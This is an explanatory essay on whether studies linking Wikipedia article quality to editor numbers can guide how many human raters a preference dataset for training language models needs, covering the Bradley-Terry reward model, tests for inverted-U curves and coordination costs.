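# How many human raters a preference dataset needs, and whether Wikipedia's editor numbers can predict it

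## Two kinds of crowd work and three meanings of "how many raters"

Crowd work is work that a community or company splits among many people, most of whom never meet. Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that anyone can edit, is a familiar product of crowd work. In a newer kind, people compare two answers from an AI system and choose the one they like better. Records of these choices are called human preference data, and developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use them to train and test their systems.

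Both kinds of work raise the question of how many people to involve. *Collaborative Development in Wikipedia* (Kane and Ransbotham, 2012) reported that medical articles improve as more people contribute, but only up to a point. The contributor curve is this relation between the number of people who edited an article and the article's quality. Whether the curve can also be used to decide how many raters to hire for a preference dataset depends on what the people in each crowd do and on what "how many raters" counts.

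### Editing a shared article

The English Wikipedia has over 7 million articles, and the basic unit of collaboration on it is a single edit, according to *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (2026), from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. An edit may add a section, fix a comma or undo someone else's work. Each editor starts from the text the last one left, and readers get one article however many people worked on it.

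Volunteers also grade the articles. Wikipedia's content assessment guideline describes seven main grades, which mainly reflect how factually complete an article is and, to a lesser extent, its language and layout.

| Grade | What a reader gets | Who awards it |
|---|---|---|
| Stub | Little more than a dictionary definition | Any editor |
| Start | Some meaningful content, but most readers need more | Any editor |
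| C | Enough for a casual reader, with important gaps or irrelevant material | Any editor |
| B | A mostly complete article that may not satisfy a serious student | Any editor |
| Good article | Something useful to nearly all readers, close to professional quality | Usually one independent reviewer |
| A | A fairly complete treatment in which a non-expert would miss nothing | Generally at least two editors in agreement |
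| Featured article | A definitive source | Several reviewers |

Editors may assign the four lower grades even to articles they wrote themselves. The guideline describes the ratings as "somewhat subjective" and the differences among Stub, Start and C as fairly subjective. The grades have an order but no defined distances between them, so the step from Start to C may not be as large as the step from Good article to A.

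The contributor curve counts people for writing an article, not for grading it. A Good article may have had hundreds of editors and a single reviewer. Because the grade depends mostly on completeness, an editor who adds a missing fact or reference can improve what the graders assess.

### Choosing between two responses

Raters for a preference dataset choose between texts and don't edit them. A comparison is one prompt with two model responses, and a preference label is one rater's choice between those responses. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) lists the minimum contents of such a dataset as a prompt, two responses and the rater's preference. Developers first collected this kind of data on a large scale for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method.

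Raters are asked to choose between responses because, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Raters often mark the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, which developers commonly reduce to a plain "A" or "B" before training. The chosen response only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be incorrect.

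The leading laboratories mostly keep secret how they collect preference data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Outsiders also don't know how many of the labels behind the latest models come from people rather than other AI systems.

Developers fit a reward model to the labels. This is a model, usually itself a language model with a small addition, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

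P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert derives the formula above from a simpler idea. Each response has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r) gives the formula and lets the scores take any value, including negative ones.

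Suppose two responses explain why the sky is blue. Response A mentions the scattering of short wavelengths and scores 2.0, while response B is vague and scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same chance because only the difference matters, and equal scores would give 0.5.

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.20 if the rater picked A and 1.70 if the rater picked B, so a vote for the vague answer narrows the gap between the two scores much more than a vote for the clear one widens it.

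Under this formula, a label is like a flip of a biased coin. If the 0.82 is right, about one rater in five will choose B, so a dataset with a single label for this comparison may record B as the winner. Asking a second rater about the same two responses repeats the flip with the same probability, while a new pair of responses has its own probability.

The formula has no term for who the rater is, so it treats raters as interchangeable. Lambert calls it a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". In *Lecture 8*, he lists what the single score has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the interface they used. If raters were interchangeable, it would not matter whether a thousand labels came from ten people or a thousand.

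### Three counts that go by one name

"How many raters?" can be a question about any of these:

- **Raters per comparison**, or m: how many people independently judge the same two responses.
- **Total labels**: the number of comparisons times m. The label budget is the total that a project can pay for.
- **The rater pool**: all the distinct people who contributed at least one label.

A dataset of six comparisons is enough to distinguish the three meanings. Four raters can form six different pairs. If each pair labels one comparison, every comparison has two raters, and each rater supplies three of the twelve labels.

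| Version of the dataset | Comparisons | Raters per comparison | Total labels | Rater pool | Labels per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Only raters per comparison changes | 3 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Only total labels changes | 12 | 2 | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| Only the rater pool changes | 6 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 1 |

Each of the last three rows doubles or triples one count and leaves the other two unchanged. The number of comparisons, the number of labels per person, or both change to make this possible. The three counts are not fully independent, however. If nobody judges the same comparison twice, the pool cannot be smaller than m, and it can never be larger than the total number of labels.

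Real datasets differ in the same ways. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) describes MultiPref as having four labels on every comparison. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) drew on 1,500 people but assigned one participant to each conversation, so no conversation has a second person's ratings. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used fewer than 20 trained annotators for its human labelling, but its collection has tens of millions of preference pairs, most of them curated automatically. The number of raters per item can also vary within a dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts, which are only part of its collection.

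*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) defines the label budget as N × K, the number of items times the number of responses per item. If the budget is fixed, doubling the responses per item halves the number of items. Similarly, dividing a fixed number of comparisons among more judges leaves fewer comparisons per judge. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) finds that adding judges can make a ranking of models worse when the total number of comparisons is small, because the method then has too little data from each judge, but improves the ranking once the total is large.

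Readers cannot always recover these numbers from published files. Jha wanted to compare groups of annotators in HelpSteer2, another widely used dataset, but could not because it contains combined scores with no record of who gave them.

### Diminishing returns and the inverted U

The phrase "only up to a point" hides a second ambiguity. Under diminishing returns each added person helps less than the one before, though the total still rises. An inverted U is a curve that rises to a peak and then falls, so that added people eventually do harm. Here are two invented projects, with quality in points:

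| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 15.5 |
| Inverted U | 8 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 6 |

The projects are identical with one or two people, and even a third person improves both. But if a fourth offers to work for free, only the first project should accept.

Researchers often call both diminishing returns and an inverted U "curvilinear", which means only that the relation is not a straight line. Pierce and Aguinis (2013), in *The Too-Much-of-a-Good-Thing Effect in Management*, deliberately use the word for both. They argue that every apparently beneficial input reaches a point after which more of it either stops helping or starts to hurt, and they treat going past that point as a mistake in both cases, since the extra input is wasted at best. That is reasonable for a manager who pays for the input, but it is less useful to someone choosing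 a number of raters, because waste and harm call for different calculations. Under diminishing returns, the right number depends on price. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team put its cost at between $0.10 and $0.70 per annotated pair, and a project with cheap labels should use more raters than one that hires physicians. Past the peak of an inverted U, adding raters makes the result worse even if they are free.

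Kane and Ransbotham use "curvilinear" in their abstract, and their hypothesis makes clear that they mean the inverted U.

### What it would take to predict rater numbers from Wikipedia

The contributor curve could be a guide to rater numbers in a weak sense or a strong one. In the weak sense, only its shape carries over. If article quality falls once too many people edit, and label quality also falls once too many people rate, then the Wikipedia curve is a fair warning against using too many raters, even if it can't predict how many is too many. It would not be enough for both curves to flatten, since almost any curve flattens eventually.

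The fall has to be real on the Wikipedia side too, which is harder to establish than it sounds. Researchers usually look for an inverted U, as Kane and Ransbotham did, by fitting a quadratic equation, which contains the number of people and its square. They take a significant negative squared term as evidence of a peak. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, explains that this can mislead because a quadratic curve cannot level off and stay level. If the data rise steeply and then flatten, the fitted curve must eventually come down, even if the data never fall.

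Simonsohn's example is a survey that seemed to show that workers were most creative at moderate levels of AI use. On a seven-point scale of use, 38% of the workers fell between 1 and 2, and fewer than 10% between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn removed the low group, the drop in creativity at high levels of use disappeared, although every high-use observation was still in the data.

An earlier post on Data Colada, the blog where Simonsohn's piece appeared, makes the same point about a logarithmic curve, which the quadratic method can classify as an inverted U even though it never stops rising and only flattens. The post proposes instead fitting one straight line up to the supposed peak and another beyond it, and accepting the inverted U only if the second line slopes down by more than chance would explain. In data on star players in sports teams, the inverted U passed this test for basketball (p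 = .026 for the second line) but not for soccer (p = .53).

Finding that the two downturns had the same cause would be more useful than finding that they had the same shape. The usual explanation for the downturn on Wikipedia is coordination cost, the effort and quality lost because people working on one product must fit their work together. If raters had the same problem, the remedies that work for editors might also work for them, and we could predict which rating projects were at risk. If labels got worse for some other reason, the resemblance would be a coincidence. For example, if the later hires were careless, the remedy would be better screening, and a project with enough careful raters could keep growing.

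The strongest kind of prediction is a headcount, which requires converting the peak number of editors into a number of raters. Pierce and Aguinis hold that the location of a turning point depends on its context, which is a reason for caution even when applying a peak from one group of Wikipedia articles to another. Editors and raters also contribute different amounts of work. One editor may fix a typo and another may write most of an article over several years, while a rater in the Skywork project spent between ten seconds and five minutes on a pair.

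A team applying Wikipedia's numbers would also have to choose among the three counts. Suppose article quality peaked at fifty editors, and a team with 10,000 comparisons to label wanted to use the same number. Fifty raters per comparison would require 500,000 labels, or $250,000 at 50 cents each. A pool of fifty people, with one rater per comparison, would require 10,000 labels and cost $5,000.

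## What the Wikipedia studies measured

The figure of fifty editors in that calculation is made up, because Kane and Ransbotham never state how many people an article needs. They report a peak but do not explain the scale they measure it on, and their evidence for a fall beyond it is weaker than they suggest in their abstract. Other studies disagree on whether articles with more editors are better, worse or no different.

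### The study of medical articles

Editors who look after Wikipedia's coverage of one subject often form a WikiProject. Kane and Ransbotham downloaded the history of the articles in WikiProject Medicine up to June 2009, which comprised 2,029,443 revisions of 16,068 articles by 40,479 contributors. They measured an article's quality by the grade the project's editors had given it, from Stub to Featured article, and by how often people viewed it, which they took as a sign of how much the public valued it.

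For the grades they fitted an ordinal logistic regression, a method designed for ranked categories like these. The method multiplies each characteristic of an article by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into the odds of a higher grade rather than a lower one. The number of contributors enters the sum twice, once as it is and once squared:

0.269 × contributors − 0.186 × contributors²

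As the number of contributors increases from zero, this expression rises at first, then falls once the squared term grows faster than the other term. Both coefficients are statistically significant (p < 0.001), and Kane and Ransbotham conclude that extra contributors raise quality up to an optimal point and lower it after that.

The model of page views used 124,711 monthly observations from December 2007 to June 2009. The coefficient is again positive for contributors (12.28) and negative for contributors squared (−6.78). The model also includes the article's views from the previous month, with a coefficient of 0.971. Popularity changes slowly, so last month's views predict most of this month's, and the contributor terms can account for only part of the small remainder.

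### From coefficients to a number of editors

A curve of the form b₁x + b₂x² has the slope b₁ + 2b₂x. When b₂ is negative, the slope reaches zero and the curve peaks at:

x = b₁ / (2|b₂|)

For the grades this gives 0.269 / (2 × 0.186), or about 0.72. For page views it gives 12.28 / (2 × 6.78), or about 0.91.

No article has 0.72 of an editor, so Kane and Ransbotham must have rescaled the number of contributors before they fitted the model. They do not say how, and the answer depends entirely on that step:

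| If one unit of "contributors" is | The peak for grades is at |
|---|---|
| A hundred people | 72 people |
| A thousand people | About 720 people |
| One unit of the natural logarithm of the number of people | 2 people |
| One standard deviation above the average article | An unknown number, without the average and the standard deviation |

The last row, in which the variables are standardised, is the most plausible reading because researchers often do this. But if Kane and Ransbotham standardised the squared number separately, the formula for the peak does not apply to their coefficients.

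The expression above peaks at 0.72, where it equals about 0.097, and raising e to that power gives 1.10. Moving from zero on the unknown scale to the best possible number of contributors therefore improves the odds of a higher grade by about 10%. The model's fit also improved only slightly when Kane and Ransbotham added the contributor terms and two measures of what else the contributors had worked on. Pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, rose from 36.74% to 37.30%.

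In a companion paper, *Network Characteristics and the Value of Collaborative User-Generated Content*, Ransbotham, Kane and Lurie (2012) studied page views in the same WikiProject. Their abstract reports a curvilinear relation between the number of distinct contributors and viewership, but it doesn't give a specific number of contributors either.

Even a peak measured in people would depend on whom the researchers counted. *Codification and Collaboration* (Kane and Ransbotham, 2012), published later the same year, described WikiProject Medicine as 16,244 articles with 147,362 distinct contributors. That is 1% more articles than in the first study and more than three and a half times as many people, but only about a third more revisions. One possible reason is that the studies differed in how they counted people who edit without an account, whom Wikipedia identifies only by their internet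 address. Whatever the reason, an article could have fifty contributors under one count and far more under the other.

Yasseri and Kertész (2012) published the only headcount, in *Value production in a collaborative environment*. They plotted how many people had edited each of 3,122 Featured articles. None had fewer than five editors, and the most common number was about 22, which they suggest "could be considered as the optimal number of editors". But the most common number among Featured articles isn't necessarily the best. Suppose 100 Featured articles have 22 editors each and 50 have 500 each, while Wikipedia as a whole has 50,000 articles with 22 editors and only 1,000 with 500. Then 0.2% of the articles with 22 editors are Featured, compared with 5% of those with 500. To find an optimum, Yasseri and Kertész would have had to compare Featured articles with the others at each number of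 editors.

### Whether quality really falls

A significant negative squared term is weak evidence of a downturn, and it is misleading for data as skewed as contributor counts. Most Wikipedia articles have few editors, while Yasseri and Kertész found some with around 10,000. In an invented example with eight articles, quality rises by exactly one point each time the number of editors doubles, so more editors are always better. The last row gives the quadratic curve that best fits these points.

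| Editors | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fitted quadratic | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The fitted curve peaks at about 7.5 at 96 editors, between the last two columns, and then falls. The squared term is significant (p = 0.03) even with only eight articles. A researcher who applied the usual test would report an inverted U and advise against having 128 editors, even though the article with 128 editors is the best of the eight.

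Whether a false downturn appears depends partly on how steeply the data rise at the start. In the 2025 post on AI and creativity, Simonsohn also generated three artificial datasets in which creativity always rose with AI use. The dataset with the steepest initial rise produced a false downturn at high AI use, and the one with the gentlest did not.

The remedy from the earlier Data Colada post, fitting a separate straight line on each side of a breakpoint, is now called the two-lines test. It avoids the problem because it measures the slope at high values using only the data there. In *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) does not force the lines to meet, and accepts an inverted U only if the rise and the fall are both statistically significant.

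In the invented example, every possible second line slopes upward, so the test correctly rejects the inverted U. Each line estimates the average slope in its own region, which is enough to show whether the direction changes, even if the lines don't match the true curve.

The choice of breakpoint also affects the risk of missing a real downturn. The earlier Data Colada post proposed splitting the data at the peak of the quadratic. Simonsohn later found in simulations that this was the worst of the options for detecting genuine U shapes, and replaced it with a procedure called "Robin Hood", which moves the breakpoint to give more statistical strength to the weaker line. A reader, Yair Heller, then found a case in which the test gave false positives about 20% of the time because the data were noisier on one side of the breakpoint. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that allow for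 unequal noise.

The economists Lind and Mehlum proposed an earlier correction in *With or Without U?*. Their test requires the fitted curve to slope significantly upward at the low end of the data and downward at the high end. This rules out peaks that lie outside the data, but Simonsohn objects that the test is valid only if the true relation is quadratic, because it takes the slopes from the fitted quadratic. The invented example above has no downturn, yet its fitted curve slopes down at 128 editors.

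Kane and Ransbotham published before the two-lines test existed, and they relied on the coefficients. In their analysis of page views, they also compared the quadratic with a straight line and a logarithmic curve, which flattens but never turns down. They scored each with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how poorly a curve fits and adds a penalty for each extra coefficient, so lower scores are better. The quadratic scored 18 points lower than the straight line and 7 points lower than the logarithmic curve.

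The logarithmic curve therefore beat the straight line by 11 points, so letting the curve flatten, without any downturn, gave most of the quadratic's improvement over the straight line. The remaining 7 points favour the quadratic over the logarithmic curve by about 33 to 1, using the usual conversion, exp(7/2). But the logarithmic curve is only one kind of flattening curve. One that rises quickly and then stays level could fit better than both, and Kane and Ransbotham do not report trying one. In a dataset this large, a logarithmic curve could also lose 7 points by fitting slightly badly among articles with few contributors, where nobody expects a downturn.

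Another result in the same paper makes a single peak even harder to defend. In a second version of the page-view model, Kane and Ransbotham let the effect of contributors change with the article's age. The two coefficients become:

- contributors: 48.579 − 27.487 × age
- contributors squared: −61.869 + 42.469 × age

Kane and Ransbotham's table gives age as the natural logarithm of years. For a one-year-old article the logarithm is zero, and the peak is at 0.39 on the unknown contributor scale. For a three-year-old article it is at 0.60. The squared coefficient turns positive at about 4.3 years, so for articles a little older than that the model has no peak and predicts more views with every added contributor. This assumes that age was not also rescaled, which the numbers support. At 3.7 years, a plausible typical age in 2009, the two formulas give 12.6 and −6.3, close to the simpler model's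 12.28 and −6.78.

These curves are still quadratic, so they have the weakness described above. If they are accurate, the number of contributors beyond which views decline varies with an article's age, and many of Wikipedia's oldest medical articles had no such number.

### What it means to hold length fixed

Kane and Ransbotham's grade regression holds fixed an article's importance, age, daily views, length, reading difficulty, depth of sections, external references, multimedia content and share of anonymous contributions. Some of these, such as importance and age, are reasonable to hold fixed, because an important old topic would have more editors and a better article even if the number of editors had no effect on quality. Holding length fixed is harder to justify, because Wikipedia's grades mainly reflect completeness, and editors make an article more complete largely by making it longer.

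Suppose two articles each have 20,000 characters, but 30 people wrote one and 300 wrote the other. The 270 extra people did not make the second article any longer. They may have corrected errors or improved the wording, but they may also have undone each other's changes. If they had doubled the article's length instead, the regression would have compared it with other articles of 40,000 characters and attributed the improvement to length. Its contributor coefficients therefore leave out much of the good that new editors do. Quality can decline with more editors among articles of equal length even if articles steadily improve as they gain editors and grow.

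There is evidence that editors improve articles in this way. According to the Stanford business school article *For Wikipedia's Army of Volunteer Editors, Content Begets Content*, the economists Aaltonen and Seiler found that existing text attracts further contributions, and that without this effect Wikipedia's articles on the Roman Empire would have been 45% shorter in 2011. The growth came from more editors rather than harder work by each one, and longer articles also improved on measures such as the number of references. Kane and Ransbotham also hold references fixed.

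Leaving article length out of the regression would also cause a problem, because a disease that takes more explaining may both need a longer article and attract more editors. The estimated effect of the number of contributors would then include the effect of the subject's size. To separate the two, researchers would need to follow the same articles as people join, or find something that brings in editors for reasons unrelated to the subject.

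### Better articles attract more editors

Contributors and quality can also be related because quality attracts contributors. Every reader of a Wikipedia article can edit it, so anything that makes an article more popular also gives it more potential editors. Kane and Ransbotham expected this and tested it with a second equation, in which page views predict the number of contributors with a positive and significant coefficient of 0.103. In a related paper on the same WikiProject, they call the result a "virtuous cycle between viewers and contributors".

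To separate the effect of contributors on views from the effect of views on contributors, they estimated both equations together. This requires something that changes the number of contributors without directly changing the number of views, and they chose page protection, which restricts who may edit an article. Protected articles had significantly fewer new contributors. But Wikipedia protects pages partly to stop vandalism, and vandals may prefer pages that many people will see. If so, protection is related to views in a way that doesn't depend on the number of contributors, and the method does not fully separate cause from effect. The grade regression has no second equation, so its coefficients mix effects in both directions.

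When good articles attract editors, the rising part of the contributor curve looks steeper than it should. The falling part could also reflect which articles attract editors. Kane and Ransbotham found that older articles gain contributors more slowly, and suggest that readers may find them complete. If finished articles stopped attracting editors while troubled ones, perhaps on disputed treatments, kept gaining them, the troubled articles would end up with the most contributors. Quality would then appear to fall at the far end of the curve even if no editor had made an article worse.

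### Other studies disagree

Wilkinson and Huberman (2008), in *Assessing the value of cooperation in Wikipedia*, found no sign of a downturn. They analysed 50 million edits by 4.8 million contributors and compared 1,211 Featured articles with the rest of the English Wikipedia. Popular subjects attract more editing, so they compared articles with the same PageRank, Google's measure of a web page's prominence, and excluded edits made to Featured articles while they were on Wikipedia's front page. At almost every level of PageRank, Featured articles had more edits and more distinct editors.

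Wilkinson and Huberman also adjusted the edit counts for article age. An article gains new edits roughly in proportion to those it already has, with much randomness, so older articles have higher and more spread-out counts. They therefore measured how far each article's count, on a logarithmic scale, was above or below the average for its age. With this adjustment, the one exception in the earlier comparison, at a PageRank of 7, disappeared.

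This is strong evidence that the best articles tend to have more editors, but comparing two averages cannot show whether quality peaks at some number of editors. Featured articles could have more editors on average even if quality fell once the number became very large. The comparison also cannot show that the editors caused the quality. Wilkinson and Huberman think causation probably runs in both directions and consider it "most likely impossible" to separate the two in the aggregate.

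Later work has not produced a consensus. Robert and Romero, in *The Influence of Diversity and Experience on the Effects of Crowd Size*, reviewed the literature in 2017 and found results of every kind:

- **Positive:** Wilkinson and Huberman, as well as studies by Carillo and Okoli (2011), Choi and colleagues (2013) and Arazy and colleagues (2013).
- **No significant relation:** studies by Arazy and Nov (2010), Arazy and colleagues (2011) and Kane (2011), all of which included the number of editors only as a control variable.
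- **Negative:** a 2006 study by Arazy and colleagues, in which larger groups performed worse partly because they were more diverse.
- **Dependent on something else:** studies by Kittur and colleagues in which the relation varied with how unevenly editors shared the work.

The studies with no significant relation deserve some caution, because the variables that interest the researchers may take up part of a control variable's effect, as length does in the medical study. Kane is an author on both sides of this disagreement, which suggests that the choice of statistical model matters as much as the choice of encyclopedia.

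Robert and Romero studied 4,317 Wikipedia film articles, which had an average of 198 editors and a maximum of 2,618. On average, article quality rose with the number of editors, though the strength of this relation depended on who the editors were. They used the logarithm of the number of editors in a linear model, which describes diminishing returns well. However, the quality predicted by such a model either always rises or always falls with the number of editors, so it could not have detected an inverted U.

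Two studies from 2020 looked at change over time. In *Effects of stigmergic and explicit coordination on Wikipedia article quality*, Crowston and Rezgui point out that most earlier researchers compared different articles at a single moment, which makes it impossible to tell whether editors improve articles or good articles attract editors. They identify two exceptions, in which researchers measured quality at least twice and adjusted for the starting level. In both, articles with more editors did worse. Kittur and Kraut, who conducted one of the two, attribute the result to the difficulty of coordinating a large group. These negative results come from a better design than most of the positive ones and are the best evidence that additional editors can do harm.

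Crowston and Rezgui followed 23 articles from as early as 2001 until 2015 and counted edits rather than people. They used each article's edits in one year to predict its quality at the start of the next. Doubling the number of substantial, well-intentioned edits made without discussion predicted a gain of about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and doubling the number of minor ones predicted a quarter of a point. More work on an article seems to help, but a few busy editors can do as much work as many occasional ones.

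Lin and Wang (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, studied all the Featured articles on the Chinese Wikipedia with a Cox regression, which estimates how a factor changes the rate at which an event occurs. As the number of participants increased, both gains and losses in quality became more likely. This may explain some of the disagreement among the other studies, since the net effect would depend on which articles the researchers chose and when they looked at them.

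### How reliable the grades are

Most of these studies measure quality by Wikipedia's own grades, so the quality plotted in the contributor curve is itself a human rating. A lower grade may be just one editor's opinion. If graders often disagreed, a real relation between the number of editors and quality would be harder to detect, and systematic grading errors could create a false one.

Kane and Ransbotham checked the grades with two fourth-year medical students, who independently assessed 120 randomly chosen articles. The students reached an interrater reliability of 85% and then resolved their disagreements. Their reconciled ratings agreed with the project's grades 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the grades match the judgment of people with medical training, at least for ordinary articles. It is weaker evidence for the best articles, because fewer than one in a thousand articles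 on the English Wikipedia were Featured in 2012, according to the figures in Yasseri and Kertész. Unless medical articles were far better than average, a random sample of 120 would probably contain no Featured articles.

Kittur and Kraut took the opposite approach in their 2008 study, collecting 20 outside ratings for each of six articles. Averaging 20 ratings largely cancels out the quirks of individual raters, so each article's average is fairly dependable. But six articles cannot cover all seven grades, and they are too few to show whether graders are equally accurate for articles with ten editors and articles with a thousand.

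Researchers also differ in how they turn grades into numbers. Kane and Ransbotham's ordinal method uses only the order of the grades. Robert and Romero left out Stub and Start articles and scored the others from 1 for C to 4 for Featured, which treats the step from C to B as equal to the step from Good to Featured. Over 70% of their articles were C-class, so they repeated the analysis without those articles and found similar trends.

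Crowston and Rezgui also accounted for the rise in Wikipedia's standards over the years. They used a program called ORES to score each article by the same criteria at the start of every year. In a study based on Wikipedia's own grades, an article's grade may date from a time when the rules were easier. The article may also have changed a great deal since it was graded, especially if hundreds of people have edited it.

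## Why added editors stop helping

A new editor brings time and knowledge to an article but may not improve it. The usual explanation is that editors spend time coordinating that they could have spent writing. If so, the effect of extra editors should depend on how they organise the work and what kind of work it is.

### How the cost grows

Edits to one article depend on each other. Suppose an editor changes the treatment section of an article on asthma because doctors no longer recommend a drug. The introduction and a table further down may still recommend it. If someone else is moving that table to a new section, the two editors have to notice each other's work. If they disagree about the drug, they have to settle the matter, either by discussing it on the article's talk page or by repeatedly undoing each other's edits.

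Each new editor makes changes that all the others may have to take into account. A group of n editors has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so five editors form 10 pairs, ten form 45 and fifty form 1,225. The film articles in Robert and Romero's study had 198 editors on average, enough for 19,503 pairs.

The argument comes from Brooks's book on software projects, *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks pointed out that managers can trade workers for months only when the workers don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton. Programmers do need to communicate, and Brooks divided that burden into training, which grows in proportion to the number of workers, n, and communication between pairs, which grows as n(n − 1)/2.

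Brooks's Law, which he admitted was "oversimplifying outrageously", is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". In his example, three programmers have four months to do twelve person-months of work, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine person-months remain, with two months to go, so the manager hires two more people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves only two people working on the program. At the end of that month, five people have one month to do at least seven person-months of work. Redividing the work among five people instead of three also wastes some of what the team has already done. The project finishes about as late as if the manager had hired nobody.

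Wikipedia articles have no deadline, and nobody has to train newcomers before they can edit, so only the growth in the number of pairs carries over. To see how this could produce a peak, suppose each editor has ten hours and spends a quarter of an hour on each person they coordinate with. The table shows the total hours left for writing if every pair has to coordinate, and if everyone coordinates only with a core of three editors.

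| Editors | Possible pairs | Hours left, every pair coordinates | Hours left, core of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 45 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 77.5 | 88 |
| 20 | 190 | 105 | 173 |
| 30 | 435 | 82.5 | 258 |
| 40 | 780 | 10 | 343 |

If every pair coordinates, the twenty-first editor contributes ten hours but adds ten hours of coordination, and every later editor adds more coordination time than they contribute. With a core of three, each newcomer adds only an hour and a half of coordination, and the table has no peak. The same people with the same amount of time can therefore produce either an inverted U or a steady rise, depending on how they coordinate.

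The core has limits too. With 40 editors, each core member spends 9.75 of every 10 hours dealing with the other 39. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, found a milder version of this on the English Wikipedia. Since the site's peak around 2007, the number of people active on article talk pages has fallen by 75%, but edits there have fallen by only 45%. Those who remain make about twice as many edits each, and Reeves and colleagues warn that these editors may burn out.

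Real articles also need less coordination than the table's third column implies. Most pairs of editors never need to speak, and someone who corrects a spelling mistake and leaves creates almost no work for the others. The number of pairs is an upper limit on the coordination an article might need, so we can't determine from the formula alone where, or whether, quality starts to fall.

### Evidence from software teams

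Brooks's argument is easier to test on programmers than on encyclopedia editors because programmers leave detailed records of who changed what. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) studied 201 open-source GitHub projects with teams of between 2 and 1,711 people. It measured productivity in several ways, such as the number of lines of code each member changed. Doubling team size was associated with a 22% to 30% drop in output per member.

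Total output still rises with team size, despite this substantial drop in productivity per person. Twice as many people at 70% of their former productivity produce 1.4 times as much, and at 78% they produce 1.56 times as much. These are diminishing returns, not an inverted U. The figures don't measure code quality.

Gote and colleagues also fitted quadratic curves to look for an optimal team size. Output per member peaked on two of their eight measures, at 7 people on one and 19 on the other. Both peaks disappeared once they accounted for how many colleagues' code each person edited and how much of the editing was on other people's code. Even before making these adjustments, they thought treating either number as the optimal size would probably be misleading.

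Gote and colleagues' most direct evidence that coordination reduces output is that output per member was much lower in teams whose members spent more of their effort on code someone else had written. Other researchers have reported that larger teams are more productive per person. Gote and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to poor selection of projects, since GitHub has many personal projects, copies and repositories that contain no software. The program used to extract the data can matter too. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three studies of software development with four programs. The main conclusions of two studies held with every program, but the conclusion of the third depended on which one was used.

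### How editors divide the work

The most informative test on Wikipedia is Kittur and Kraut's 2008 study, *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds in Wikipedia*. They used Wikipedia's grades to measure how the quality of 23,619 articles changed over six-month periods. They counted editors on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts as one unit, whether from 10 editors to 20 or from 100 to 200.

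Each doubling of the number of editors went with a gain of 0.053 quality classes, where one class is the step from one grade to the next. At that rate, gaining a full class would take about 19 doublings (1 / 0.053). An article that started with one editor would need more than half a million.

The average doesn't distinguish articles on which a few people did most of the work from articles on which everyone did a little. Kittur and Kraut measured this editor concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every editor makes the same number of edits and approaches 1 if one person makes nearly all of them. If four editors make 20 edits in total, the Gini coefficient is 0.10 when the edits are split 6, 6, 4 and 4, and 0.50 when they are split 14, 3, 2 and 1.

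With concentration in the model, the predicted change in quality for each doubling of editors is:

0.003 + 0.248 × (Gini − 0.26)

Doubling the number of editors makes almost no difference when the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly editors shared the work, is at its average of 0.26. Doubling predicts a gain of about 0.06 classes at 0.50 and a loss of about 0.04 at 0.10, and the loss becomes a gain at about 0.25. Articles with more editors did worse only if those editors shared the work fairly evenly, a condition Crowston and Rezgui leave out when they describe the study.

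The formula also has no peak. Above a Gini coefficient of 0.25, it predicts higher quality with each doubling of editors, however many the article already has, and below 0.25 it predicts lower quality. Kittur and Kraut therefore give no support to the inverted U suggested by the regression for medical articles, in which quality rises up to some number of editors and then declines.

Discussion had the opposite interaction with the number of editors. Using an article's talk page was associated with improvement when there were few editors and with decline when there were many. This fits the arithmetic of pairs, because five people can follow a conversation that fifty can't. But *Beyond Wikipedia*, Kittur and Kraut's later study of 6,811 other wikis, did not find the same pattern. According to AcaWiki's summary, both discussion and concentration seemed to become more effective at managing conflict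 as a wiki grew. The two results can both be right, because the later study measured conflict rather than quality and compared whole wikis rather than articles. Together, though, they make it risky to treat "large groups shouldn't talk" as a general rule.

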